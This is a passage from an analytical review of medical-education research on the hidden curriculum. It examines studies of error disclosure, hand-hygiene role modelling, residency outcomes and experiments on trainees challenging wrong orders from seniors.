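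The size of the programme is another reason for doubt. Its six sessions trained at most 258 of about 5,000 clinical faculty. Yet at least 472 respondents in 2013 said they had received training in disclosure, so many of them must have been trained elsewhere or been counting the lecture. Etchegaray and colleagues say they can't determine what their training contributed.

Their comparison of trained and untrained faculty makes the earlier survey by Martinez and colleagues harder to interpret. In 2013, 79 per cent of the trained respondents described their workplace as open about serious errors, compared with 58 per cent of the untrained. Training may have changed how they saw the same departments, in which case a questionnaire about the workplace partly measures training. Or open departments may have sent more people for training, in which case a questionnaire about training partly measures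 the workplace. An analysis that reports separate numbers for training and the workplace makes them look more distinct than they are.

Etchegaray and colleagues also examined which factors were associated with an intention to disclose a tenfold overdose of insulin. Among untrained faculty, people who rated their department's safety culture and teamwork more highly were more likely to say they would disclose it. Among trained faculty, these ratings had no significant association with the intention, although views on disclosure itself still did. One possible explanation is that training makes doctors' intentions depend less on the general atmosphere around them, which would be close to the opposite of the workplace cancelling the effect of training. The finding comes from volunteers answering a hypothetical question, but researchers could fairly easily look for the same pattern among students.

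### Teaching students about the hidden curriculum itself

One paediatric resident in Toronto told Wong and colleagues that some senior physicians did not take disclosure as seriously as others. The resident had seen the bad example and still thought that patients should hear about errors. Holmes and colleagues (2014), in *Harnessing the hidden curriculum*, want schools to teach students to do this deliberately. They propose four steps for students who are moving from the classroom to the wards:

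1. Priming: teachers tell students that a hidden curriculum exists and discuss why people conform to the group around them.
2. Noticing: students learn to recognise moments when they feel pressure to do something that they may regard as unprofessional, and to observe their own motives and actions.
3. Processing: students analyse these experiences together, with guidance.
4. Choosing: teachers support students in selecting the behaviour that fits the kind of doctor they want to become.

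Suppose a student sees a resident record a check he never made. If she has been primed, she expects shortcuts like this and knows that she may be inclined to go along with them. When the resident asks her to do the same, she notices that she wants to agree because he has been friendly. Later she discusses it with classmates, some of whom have had similar requests, and decides what to do next time.

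The method seems best suited to countering imitation, normalisation and the wish to belong, because these can affect a student without her noticing. A student who has written down in her first week that a shortcut alarmed her will find it harder to regard it as normal in her sixth month. The method does much less about fear. Liao already knew that he was afraid to admit he couldn't remove a placenta. In the earlier worked example, reflection would not change how likely the senior is to listen or to punish the student, or how bad the punishment would be for her. It could only make her care more about preventing the harm. The discussions might help indirectly if students found out that others shared their doubts and agreed to back one another up.

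Priming could also backfire. A student who has heard for an hour that seniors punish honesty may arrive on a friendly ward expecting punishment and keep quiet. Lawrence, Mhlaba and Stewart (2018), in *The hidden curricula of medical education*, the scoping review discussed earlier, advise educators not to dwell on the hidden curriculum's negative effects. Teachers could apply this advice by asking students to bring an example of a senior who handled an error well along with one who didn't.

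Holmes and colleagues proposed their four steps based on existing literature, but did not test whether students who go through them behave differently on the ward. Better essays about professionalism wouldn't be enough to show a change in behavior, since students who have spent weeks discussing conformity will know what their teachers hope to read. A school could randomly assign clerkship groups to either the four steps or the same number of hours of ordinary safety teaching, then count the reports each group files with the hospital. Mohsin and colleagues were already working with their hospitals to let people identify themselves as medical students when filing a report, which would make it possible to count reports without relying on students' memories. Observers would have to record whether students speak up.

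## Observed behaviour on the wards and results years after training

Hand washing is much easier to observe than speaking up. Hospitals teach everyone who touches patients to clean their hands, staff should do so many times in a shift, and an observer can see whether they do. Researchers can therefore see whether staff follow a safety lesson without relying on what staff say about it.

Lankford, Zembower and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene*, watched staff at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago before and after a move to a new building in 1999. One aim was to find out whether more sinks would increase handwashing. The 33 beds on the old cancer ward shared eight sinks, while every room in the new building had a sink for staff. Four trained observers followed staff into patients' rooms and recorded 721 occasions when staff should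 have washed their hands, for example after touching a patient or taking off gloves. Staff washed on 53 per cent of these occasions in the old building and 23 per cent in the new one. The new wards were busier and less familiar, but adding sinks was clearly not enough to increase handwashing.

The observers also noted who else was in the room. Lankford and colleagues ranked staff from attendings at the top, through residents, nurses and technicians, down to cleaners and porters. The table compares two groups: people who were with a higher-ranking colleague who did not wash their hands, and everyone else.

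| | Washed | Did not wash | Share who washed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a higher-ranking person who did not wash | 12 | 77 | 13% |
| Everybody else | 246 | 386 | 39% |

The odds of washing were 0.16 (12/77) in the first row and 0.64 (246/386) in the second, for an odds ratio of about 0.24, which the paper reports as 0.2.

"Everybody else" includes both people who were alone and the senior people themselves. In a second analysis, Lankford and colleagues used people who had entered a room alone as the baseline, and adjusted for the building, the use of gloves and what the person had been doing. The odds ratio for washing was again 0.2 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5) for people with a non-washing senior, and it was 0.4 for people with a non-washing colleague of their own rank. But people with a senior who did wash were no more likely to wash than people who entered alone (odds ratio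 0.8, interval 0.4 to 1.3). The second analysis includes 111 occasions with a non-washing senior and the first includes 89, and Lankford and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Haste could explain part of the link. If a patient is deteriorating, the resident and the nurse may both skip hand hygiene without either influencing the other, and Lankford and colleagues mention time pressure as a possible cause. They also did not record whom they observed, so a few careless people could have supplied many of the observations. They excluded medical students from the analysis of rank because they had seen few of them and found it hard to say where students ranked, so the odds ratio of 0.2 describes how employed staff behave around one another.

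### Students and their mentors

Snow, White and colleagues (2006), in *Mentor's hand hygiene practices influence student's hand hygiene rates*, observed 60 students from a nursing programme on the first and thirtieth days of a clinical rotation. On both days, the mentor's own practice predicted the student's better than anything else they measured, including the student's age, sex and earlier medical experience. Afterwards, 47 of the students filled in a questionnaire. They scored in the high 90s out of 100 for commitment to hand hygiene, belief in its necessity and ability to do it. The students' overall rate of hand hygiene was nevertheless low, which a school using only that questionnaire to evaluate its teaching would have missed.

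Two details complicate what looks like good evidence for the hidden curriculum. First, mentors' practice already predicted students' practice on day one, when mentors had hardly had time to change anyone's habits. The students were either copying on the spot or sharing their mentor's circumstances, such as a busy ward or an empty soap dispenser. Second, students with no earlier medical experience washed their hands significantly more on day 30 than on day one. If the wards had simply undone what students learned in the classroom, these novices should have got worse.

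Low handwashing rates may also be partly due to too little teaching. Lankford and colleagues cite a study of a final medical examination in which only 8.5 per cent of candidates washed their hands after touching a patient. The candidates evidently didn't expect to be marked on handwashing, which suggests that their school had not emphasised it.

Knowing the rule better doesn't seem to help much either. Barroso, Caceres and colleagues surveyed 280 trainees at Stanford for *Hand hygiene of medical students and resident physicians* (2016). Residents knew more than students (0.80 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1) but reported good hand hygiene less often (0.45 against 0.55), and knowledge did not predict behaviour. Residents may have picked up bad habits, or had more patients and less time. Only 28 per cent of those invited responded, and they described their own behaviour, so the comparison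 is weak evidence.

### Does a good example help?

If Lankford and colleagues are right that bad examples do harm but good ones have no effect, hospitals gain little from finding admirable seniors to teach trainees. Later studies are more encouraging, though some can't establish whether good examples help.

For *Getting doctors to clean their hands* (2012), Haessler, Bhagavan and colleagues secretly recruited a research assistant who was already accompanying nine medical teams at a hospital in Massachusetts. When the attending cleaned his or her hands on the way into a patient's room, 66 per cent of the rest of the team did too, compared with 42 per cent when the attending did not. Because an attending can hardly influence people who are already inside, Haessler and colleagues also looked only at those who followed the attending in, and found rates of 62 and 43 per cent. Some people who had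 walked ahead doubled back to clean their hands when they saw the attending doing it, which can't be explained by the whole team being in a hurry at the same time.

The first person to enter had a similar influence, whatever their rank (64 against 45 per cent). Haessler and colleagues couldn't separate this from the attending's influence, because the attending often entered first or second. They also found the highest rates among students, and inferred that trainees learn bad habits during residency. That inference has the same weakness as the survey comparisons between year groups.

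Becker's Hospital Review describes a study of nearly 3,000 hand hygiene opportunities at one hospital in February 2014, apparently *The Impact of Role Models on Hand Hygiene Compliance* (2015) by Dombecki, Shah and colleagues. Becker's reports that compliance was 71 per cent among people whose group leader practised hand hygiene and 29 per cent among those whose leader did not.

The most useful of these studies comes from Toronto. Kovacs-Litman, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *Do Physicians Clean Their Hands?*, placed two students on clinical rotations as covert observers for about two months. The students moved every week so that staff would not realise they were being watched. They recorded what trainees did with an attending who cleaned his or her hands, with one who did not, and with no attending present.

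| | Senior cleaned hands | Senior did not | No senior present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haessler and colleagues, entering a room | 66% | 42% | not reported |
| Dombecki and colleagues | 71% | 29% | 49% alone, 57% in a group |
| Kovacs-Litman and colleagues, trainees only | 80% | 19% | 57% |

The Massachusetts results don't contradict Lankford and colleagues. They include no figure for trainees who had no attending to follow, so the whole 24-point gap could come from bad examples lowering the rate. The 2014 study has such figures, but the effects of good and bad leaders depend on which one we use. A good leader raised compliance by 22 points and a bad one lowered it by 20, relative to people on their own. Relative to groups that had no leader, the gain was 14 points and the loss 28.

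The Toronto results contradict the Chicago results on good examples but match them closely on bad ones. In Toronto, a good example added 23 points and a bad one took away 38. As odds ratios, the effect of a good example is about 2.9, far above the Chicago interval, and the effect of a bad example is about 0.18, very close to the 0.2 in Chicago.

One possible reason is that staff in Chicago had only soap and water, often at a single sink in the patient's room, so anyone who wanted to follow a senior's example had to queue behind the senior. Staff in Massachusetts could use a dispenser of alcohol rub outside the door. The working relationships also differed between studies. Lankford and colleagues counted a nurse as senior to a technician, while the Toronto observers recorded trainees with their own attendings, whose approval matters more to them.

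Shared circumstances can't explain all of the Toronto result. Staff there cleaned their hands 75 per cent of the time when a patient was under isolation precautions and 47 per cent of the time otherwise, so an attending and a trainee might both have been responding to the sign on the door. But even if attendings had cleaned their hands with every isolated patient and no others, the precautions would explain a gap of only about 28 points, and the actual gap was 61.

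In Toronto, trainees cleaned their hands about as often with an attending present (56 per cent of the time) as without one (57 per cent). They seem to have taken the attending's conduct, rather than presence, as a sign of whether the rule was in force, much as drivers do with the police in Hafferty's comparison. If they had been trying to show a grader that they knew the rule, they should have done better in front of any attending.

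People may not notice that they copy their colleagues. In *Adherence to basic hygiene routines in an infectious disease setting*, a survey of 69 hospital staff, 59 per cent completely rejected the suggestion that they adjusted their own hand hygiene to that of their colleagues. They may have been right, since staff on an infectious disease ward have unusually good reasons to be careful. Still, trainees who are asked in an interview whether seniors influence them could easily be confident that they don't, and be mistaken.

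None of these studies included trainees who had never been taught the rule, so they can't show how an attending's influence compares with that of a lesson. Nineteen per cent of the Toronto trainees cleaned their hands beside an attending who had not, but we don't know how many would have done so without being taught.

### What auditors see

A hospital in Toronto had run a hand hygiene programme since 2007, and its auditors had recorded a rise in compliance from 43 to 87 per cent. When two students covertly observed staff, they recorded 50 per cent compliance, while the auditors recorded 84 per cent over the same period. Staff evidently cleaned their hands more often when auditors were present, an example of the Hawthorne effect, a change in behaviour caused by being watched.

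Compliance fell more among nurses, from 86 per cent with auditors present to 45 per cent without, than among doctors, from 73 to 54 per cent. The audits therefore showed doctors complying less than nurses, although doctors complied more when no auditor was there. Kovacs-Litman and colleagues think nurses recognise auditors more easily because nurses stay on one ward.

Rahe, in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, used both observers and dispensers that recorded each use, and also found that staff cleaned their hands much more when an observer was there. Training, posters and feedback had not produced a further lasting rise in hand cleaning at that hospital, which had long paid attention to infection control.

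The observers in Chicago did not hide, and they told anyone who asked that they were monitoring infection control, so hand washing there may have been even rarer when no one was watching.

### A trial that tried to change the role models

If trainees copy the staff around them, improving staff behaviour should improve trainees' behaviour too. In *Intervening with healthcare workers' hand hygiene compliance, knowledge, and perception*, Santosaningsih, Erikawati and colleagues (2017) tested something close to this at a hospital in Malang, Indonesia. They drew lots to assign four departments to different programmes. In paediatrics, they trained senior nurses to act as role models and coach their colleagues. Surgery received presentations, internal medicine received both, and obstetrics and gynaecology received neither.

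Hand hygiene in paediatrics rose from 24 to 44 per cent, the largest gain in the trial. It also rose from 10 to 20 per cent in obstetrics and gynaecology, which received no intervention. The whole hospital was preparing for a national accreditation at the time. With only one department in each group, it is impossible to separate the programme's effect from that of other events in the department.

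The students' results are the surprising ones. The table gives the share of occasions when nurses and students cleaned their hands properly, before and after.

| | Nurses | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Paediatrics (role models) | 22% → 52% | 25% → 17% |
| Surgery (presentations) | 13% → 39% | 31% → 13% |
| Internal medicine (both) | 3% → 19% | 8% → 13% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology (neither) | 14% → 19% | 8% → 22% |

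Doctors in paediatrics also improved, from 25 to 47 per cent. Students in paediatrics and surgery did not improve, although they should have if students mostly copied the staff around them, and the fall among students in surgery was statistically significant. Students improved significantly in obstetrics and gynaecology, where the nurses had hardly changed.

This result could still be consistent with the studies in Massachusetts and Toronto. Students come and go, so those observed in the second period may have arrived after the training ended. They may also copy the doctor they are following, whose behaviour could differ from the departmental average. But this trial is closer to an experiment than anything else in the hand-washing research, and it doesn't support the idea that better role models quickly improve students' behaviour.

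Researchers could learn more by following residents as they rotate between attendings and checking whether habits picked up during a month with a careless attending persist under a careful one.

### Where obstetricians trained

To look for lasting effects of training, some researchers have worked back from the records of practising doctors to the places where they trained. *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) summarises one such study, which Asch and his colleagues published in JAMA. They used hospital records of 4.9 million births in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007. The 4,124 obstetricians who delivered the babies had trained at 107 American residency programmes, 43 per cent of all such programmes in the country.

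The researchers ranked the programmes by how often their graduates' patients had major complications, such as haemorrhage, infection or a serious tear, and divided them into fifths. Women whose obstetrician trained in a programme in the best fifth had a complication rate of 10.3 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent for the worst fifth, a difference of 3.3 percentage points. These figures allow for differences in the mothers' health, age and insurance, the obstetrician's sex and experience, and whether the hospital trained residents itself.

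The researchers sorted programmes by the same outcome that they then compared, which can make the gap look larger than it is unless the analysis corrects for it. Even if residency had no effect, luck would put some programmes at the top and others at the bottom. Suppose that where obstetricians trained makes no difference, and that their own complication rates vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points (an invented figure). The average programme had about 39 graduates in the data, and the averages for programmes of that size would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The best and worst fifths would then differ by about 1.8 points, which is more than half of the reported gap.

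Programmes whose graduates had low rates of one complication also tended to have low rates of the others. This makes a fluke in a single measure less likely, but it doesn't rule out chance, because a poor obstetrician may have high rates of several complications at once.

Asch and his colleagues took more seriously the objection that the best programmes may simply attract the best applicants. They had licensing examination scores for 74 per cent of the obstetricians, mostly from around the start of residency. Adjusting for these scores left the rankings largely unchanged. Asch suggests that either the examinations don't measure clinical ability or residency matters more than what doctors learned before it. If the first explanation is right, the strongest programmes could still be choosing applicants who are more careful or better with their hands, qualities a written examination would miss.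 Graduates of admired programmes may also find work in better hospitals, with more experienced nurses and anaesthetists.

*A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* (2012) included 97 studies, only one of which linked where doctors had trained to how their patients fared years later. The reviewers could not say unequivocally whether some programmes produce better doctors.

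### Doctors who spend what their teachers spent

Complication rates depend heavily on technique, but decisions about how many scans to order or how often to call a patient back depend more on custom, so they are closer to what people mean by a hidden curriculum. In *Spending Patterns in Region of Residency Training and Subsequent Expenditures*, Chen, Petterson and colleagues (2014) examined such decisions using 2011 claims to Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. They studied 2,851 family doctors and internists who had finished residency between 1992 and 2010, and classed the regions where these doctors had trained and now worked as low, average or high spending.

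Doctors who trained in high-spending regions cost Medicare more per patient than doctors who trained in low-spending ones, even when both later worked in regions in the same spending category.

| Region where the doctors now worked | Extra yearly spending per patient by doctors trained in high-spending regions | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-spending | $1,926 | $889 to $2,963 |
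| Average | $897 | $71 to $1,723 |
| Low-spending | $533 | −$46 to $1,112 |

Across all regions the difference was $1,847 before adjustment. It fell to $522, or 7 per cent, after Chen and colleagues allowed for differences between the patients, communities and doctors. Adjustment therefore removed nearly three-quarters of the difference, and factors they could not measure may explain some of the rest.

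Doctors who had moved between high-spending and low-spending regions are the most informative, because their present surroundings differ most from those in which they trained. Only 275 had done so, 178 from high to low and 97 from low to high. Far more (1,658) worked in the same type of region as they had trained in, and many of those may never have left the area. The three spending categories are also broad, so a doctor who trained in the country's most expensive city and stayed there counts as working in the same type of region as one who moved to a region barely inside the high-spending group.

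The difference was largest among recent graduates. George Washington University's *Doctors Trained in Higher Expenditure Regions Continue to Spend More* (2014) put it at 29 per cent, or $2,434 per patient, for doctors within seven years of residency. It was smaller for those 8 to 15 years out, and no longer statistically significant at 16 to 19 years. Fitzhugh Mullan, the study's senior author, said in Commins's *Physicians Trained in High-Cost Regions Spend More* (2014) that in residency "you do what you see", and that doctors later adopt the habits of the community where they work.

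That is a reasonable interpretation, but all the claims came from one year, so nobody tracked individual doctors' habits over time. The doctors who were 16 to 19 years past training had trained in the 1990s, when teaching hospitals in different regions may have been more alike. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that there was no difference.

Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, avoided part of this problem by measuring the same doctors twice. They followed 2,714 internists who had moved to a new region after residency. A decade later, those who had moved to regions with more intensive care had become less able to recognise when a patient needed less treatment. This supports Mullan's view that later workplaces continue to shape doctors. It also counts against the idea that residency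 fixes a doctor's habits for good, though the study measured ability, and a doctor may order a scan despite knowing it is unnecessary.

Spending is also a different matter from safety, because a doctor who spends heavily isn't breaking a rule she learned in medical school and may sincerely believe that the extra tests help. The study by Chen and colleagues shows that doctors can keep the customs of one place for some years after moving to another, but it doesn't show that this is true of the habit of concealing errors.

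### Skill, selection and norms

Graduates of one residency programme might have unusually few infections after caesarean sections for several reasons. They may have done more caesareans as residents and become quicker at them. They may have been meticulous before they arrived and chosen a programme known for it. Or their attendings may have insisted that everyone scrub properly and stop the operation if somebody broke sterile technique. Only the last would be an effect of the programme's norms, but the patients' records would look the same in all three cases.

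Later research gives good reason to think that skill matters. *Variation in Case Exposure During Internal Medicine Residency* followed 793 residents in a single programme over ten academic years and found large differences in how many patients they saw and how sick those patients were. Residents in the same programme, perhaps with the same customs, can therefore finish with very different experience. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, a study of surgeons who repair damaged arteries, compared trainees' ratings six months before graduation with their patients' complications early in their careers. The association was strong among graduates of programmes with low average ratings and much weaker among graduates of programmes with high ones. How much individual competence matters therefore seems to depend on where the surgeon trained, which could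 reflect either the teaching or the customs there.

More data on complications won't distinguish between these explanations, because all three predict the same thing. Data on conduct that takes almost no skill, such as reporting a near miss or cleaning one's hands, would help more. If a surgeon trained where everybody reported near misses and still reports them in a hospital where hardly anyone does, greater skill isn't the reason. She might have been conscientious before she began residency, so researchers would also need to know whether she reported near misses then.

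## Experiments on speaking up to a senior

The researchers who observed hand washing in Chicago and Toronto could not control how attendings behaved. In an experiment, the senior can follow a script, and researchers can randomly assign trainees to different scripts. A difference between the groups is then unlikely to be due to braver students choosing kinder teachers. However, most of these experiments take place in simulators, where no patient can be harmed, and trainees may act differently on a real ward.

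### One surgeon, two scripts

In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment with 55 medical students. The students first took two personality tests and practised basic tasks on a simulator for keyhole surgery. They learned to burn tissue before cutting it, which in a real operation seals the blood vessels. The researchers then randomly assigned 28 students to an encouraging surgeon and 27 to a discouraging one.

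Each student assisted the senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. He said things like "Your opinion is important" in the encouraging version and "Do what I say. Save questions for next time" in the discouraging version. The rest of the operation was the same for everyone. At one point the surgeon told the student to cut without burning. The researchers counted a student as speaking up only if she both questioned the instruction and did not cut.

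With the encouraging surgeon, 23 of 28 students (82 per cent) spoke up. With the discouraging one, 8 of 27 (30 per cent) did. The difference is about 52 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 28 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 27) ≈ 0.114

or about 11 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 22 points on either side, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 30 to 75 points. Even the bottom of that range would be a large effect. The odds ratio is about 11.

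All the students had just learned the rule that the surgeon told them to break. In the discouraged group, 19 of 27 still failed to question him and hold back from cutting. This is good evidence that a senior's manner can stop trainees from acting on what they have learned. It doesn't show that his manner influenced them more than the lesson did, because every student had the lesson. Students who had never heard of burning before cutting would have had no reason to object to either surgeon.

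The experiment also had no neutral surgeon, so we can't tell whether encouragement made students bolder than usual, discouragement made them more timid, or both. If most of the 52-point difference came from discouragement, a hospital could concentrate on its few harshest surgeons, but if most came from encouragement, it would also have to change the merely businesslike ones.

Imitation and gradual normalisation, discussed earlier, explain this result poorly because the students had no silent colleague to copy and no months of experience with harmless shortcuts. Fear of the senior fits better, but in the discouraging script the surgeon also told students to save their questions. Some may have done as he asked, or assumed that he had a reason for changing the procedure. Having the surgeon act cold without mentioning questions would have better tested the effect of his manner alone.

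The task may also have made objecting easier than it usually is. The student was the one about to cut, so she could prevent the mistake by not cutting, whereas a student who sees a surgeon make the same mistake has to interrupt him. Under the strict scoring, a student who questioned the order but then obeyed it did not count as having spoken up, so more than 30 per cent of the discouraged group may have said something.

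A single session can't show whether the students learned to stay silent or were silent only with that surgeon. The researchers could have had everyone assist a second, neutral surgeon a month later. If the discouraged students then spoke up as often as the others, the first surgeon would have suppressed their objections without changing what they thought they should do.

### Friendly seniors and silent residents

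Experiments with anaesthesia trainees suggest that a senior's friendly manner may not be enough to get trainees to speak up. In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) put 34 trainees through a simulated airway emergency. A consultant secretly working with the researchers made clearly wrong decisions, giving each trainee four opportunities to challenge him. For each trainee, he was randomly assigned to be either strict and exclude them from decisions or open and inclusive.

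The researchers scored how effectively the trainees challenged the consultant. The highest median score was 3.5 with the inclusive consultant and 3.0 with the strict one (p = 0.06). The difference was not significant by the usual standard, and the researchers concluded that they had not shown an effect. But with only about 17 trainees in each group, they could easily have missed a useful effect. They were more confident that trainees in general had failed to challenge their senior effectively.

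*Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013) tested whether anaesthesia trainees would challenge a supervisor who ordered them to give blood to a simulated patient. The patient had explicitly refused transfusions under any circumstances, for religious reasons, so the order was harder to excuse as a technical disagreement. Most trainees obeyed, and most did not question the order even when the researchers had set up the team to be non-hierarchical.

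Residents may have absorbed the habit of deference so thoroughly that a pleasant senior can no longer undo it, which would strongly support the hidden curriculum. But the experiments also differ in other ways. Barzallo Salazar's students had practised one simple rule shortly before the surgeon broke it, whereas the anaesthesia trainees had to weigh a senior's decision in the middle of an emergency. A trainee who hesitates to let a patient bleed to death may also be making her own moral mistake rather than deferring to the senior. To find out whether years of training make people harder to encourage, researchers would have to put students and residents through the same scenario with the same two scripts.

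### An overdose ordered by telephone

In an experiment published in 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested nurses at work rather than in a simulator. They telephoned 22 nurses who were on night duty and did not know they were in a study. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a caller using the name "Dr Smith", whom none of the nurses had met, asked each nurse to find a drug called Astroten and give a patient 20 milligrams. The maximum daily dose on the label was 10 milligrams. The caller said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

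The nurses had several reasons to refuse. They didn't know the caller, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, the dose was twice the maximum, and the hospital did not allow them to give medication on a telephone order. Even so, 21 of the 22 were on their way to give the patient the pills, which were harmless, when a hidden observer stopped them.

The interviews afterwards only partly support the usual lesson that the nurses knew the order was dangerous and obeyed anyway. About half of the 21 had not noticed that the dose was too high, and the others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Training in standing up to doctors would have done little for those who had not noticed, because they first needed to check the label.

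The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. Their account combines two mechanisms discussed earlier, since breaking the rule had become normal and a nurse who insisted on following it could expect trouble. Nurses may have accepted a routine telephone order more because this was normal, and failed to query the dose more because they feared trouble. The experiment can't separate the two mechanisms, because every nurse received essentially the same call.

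Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 of them, including all 21 students, said they would not have given the drug. They evidently knew the right answer, but they weren't the nurses who had taken the phone calls, and most had not yet qualified. The contrast is a good reason to distrust answers to survey vignettes, but it doesn't show how many of the 31 would have obeyed a real call.

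In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a similar experiment, in which only two of 18 hospital nurses prepared to give an overdose ordered by telephone. The other 16 all tried to check whether the order was correct, according to Spiegeloog, a psychology magazine in Amsterdam. Chance does not plausibly explain the difference between the two experiments, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for obedience runs from about 77 to nearly 100 per cent in the first experiment and from about 1 to 35 per cent in the second.

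Rank and Jacobson had made three changes:

- The drug was Valium, which the nurses knew, instead of one that Hofling's team had invented.
- The nurses were free to consult colleagues.
- The caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew.

Knowing the drug probably mattered a good deal. A nurse who has never heard of Astroten can judge the dose only by the label, and may suppose the doctor knows something that isn't on it, whereas a nurse who has given Valium many times can recognise an overdose from experience. In the earlier worked example, familiarity with the drug raises p, the chance that she is right to object.

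Another nurse could have helped by noticing the dose, agreeing that it was too high, or sharing the blame if the doctor complained. Asking a colleague "does this look right to you?" is also less confrontational than refusing an order, and it delays the injection.

The doctor's familiar name is a less convincing explanation for the fall in obedience. A nurse who recognizes the name has less reason to suspect an impostor and refuse, and more to fear from annoying a doctor she will see again. But she also knows how to reach him to confirm the order. Because all three changes were made together, nobody can say how much each contributed, and attitudes in nursing may also have changed in the eleven years between the studies. Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight groups of nurses.

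If knowledge and colleagues explain most of the difference, the result is encouraging for education. Both experiments involved an order from someone in authority, but that authority had far less influence over nurses who could judge the order for themselves and had someone to ask. A course can supply some of that knowledge, but whether a nurse has a colleague to ask at night depends on the rota.

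Modern teams with plenty of colleagues in the room still follow wrong orders. In *Errors During Resuscitation* (Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues, 2017), 48 teams treated a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician entered and gave an incorrect order. Simply Psychology reports that exactly half of the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members challenged one another poorly or when the actor behaved more hierarchically.

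The link with the actor's behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers hadn't randomly assigned him to be more or less domineering, as Barzallo Salazar's team had done with its surgeon. He may have become more domineering with teams that let him.

### Training people to challenge

Many hospitals have tried training people to speak up to their attendings. *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) is a fairly rigorous test of such training. The 71 participants were practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions. They were attending a compulsory course on managing crises, so the study didn't depend on people who were already keen to learn about speaking up.

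The researchers randomly assigned 35 of the anaesthetists to a 50-minute workshop before a simulated case. The other 36 had the workshop after the case and a class on cardiopulmonary resuscitation before it, so that both groups had just been taught something when the case began. Syfrah (2014), a website that reproduces the trial's registration, lists lectures, discussion and role-play among the workshop's methods. Participants learned to state a concern together with a question about the other person's reasoning, and to raise the concern again if the first attempt failed.

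During the case, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each created a problem that called for speaking up. The raters, who did not know which participants had attended the workshop, found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of the three situations.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit from training. If exactly half of each group had spoken up to the surgeon, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from 23 percentage points in favour of the resuscitation class to 23 points in favour of the workshop. That range includes a gain of 15 points from the workshop, which would be well worth 50 minutes of training.

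The participants' own explanations suggest what the workshop may have lacked. In the discussions after the case, they often mentioned the repercussions they expected, but also uncertainty about whether there was a problem at all. A formula for raising concerns doesn't resolve that uncertainty. Participants described familiarity with the other person as both an obstacle and a help. Raemer and colleagues concluded that education alone was ineffective, but they tested only one short workshop for doctors who had already finished training.

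Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, had a better result with anaesthesia residents. Residents who learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision did better in a simulated emergency than those who received only general teamwork training. Residents may have more to gain than experienced anaesthetists because they have had less time to work out their own ways of objecting. The training also closely matched the situation in the test. Residents who can find the right words in a simulator may still hesitate to use them with the attending who assesses them.

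An older review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, also found some grounds for optimism. In two studies, interns and residents spoke up more after training, and in three others, more participants said they felt able to. These self-reports are much less persuasive, given how confidently Hofling's 33 respondents predicted their own conduct.

Training in speaking up often teaches people the safety rule as well as how to defend it, which makes it hard to test the effect of each. In *U Can't Touch This*, Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022) separated the two. Anaesthesia teams anaesthetised a mannequin twice while a doctor working with the researchers deliberately broke minor hygiene rules. Between rounds, every team received information about hygiene, but only some also reflected on why they stay silent and practised a simple way of speaking up. Better knowledge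 of hygiene would therefore not explain any greater improvement in those teams.

### Speaking up about how seniors treat people

Some schools train students and residents to respond to mistreatment, a problem related to but different from questioning a dose. Thivierge-Southidara, Rodriguez-Qizilbash and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised trial during a surgical clerkship to test whether adding simulation to lectures helps students identify and report intimidation (*Comparing the effectiveness of simulation as adjuncts to standardized lectures*).

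A trial like this compares two kinds of teaching, so it can show a school whether simulation is worth the extra cost, but not whether teaching has a stronger influence than the workplace. It also measured recognising and reporting intimidation, not speaking up to a surgeon in the operating room.

Researchers at McGill University in Montreal studied how surgical residents respond when they witness harassment (*Get Over It*, 2025). Thirty-two residents watched a video about harassment and how to address it, then entered a simulated clinical scenario, part of a practical examination, in which a senior resident harassed a medical student. In the 28 usable recordings, passive responses were by far the most common. Residents often delayed stepping in, or reassured the student instead of confronting the senior.

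The study was not randomised and every resident watched the video, so it can't show whether the video helped. The residents might have been even more passive without it. Still, most of them did not confront harassment even though they had watched a video about it shortly beforehand and were in an examination, where one would expect them to try to give the approved response.

In the discussions afterwards, some residents said they had feared repercussions or felt uncomfortable because of the difference in power. Others had been unsure how to address the harassment, which more practice might fix. Reassuring the student isn't necessarily a failure. A resident who quietly takes a student out of the room may help her more than one who starts an argument, though the senior may well do the same to the next student.

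### Changing the senior or training the junior

The table lists the experiments on a senior's manner alongside those on training. Each set includes a clear success and a result that was not statistically significant.

| | What differed between the groups | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barzallo Salazar and colleagues | Encouraging or discouraging surgeon | 55 medical students | 82% against 30% spoke up |
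| Friedman and colleagues, 2015 | Inclusive or strict consultant | 34 anaesthesia trainees | Highest median score 3.5 against 3.0 (p = 0.06) |
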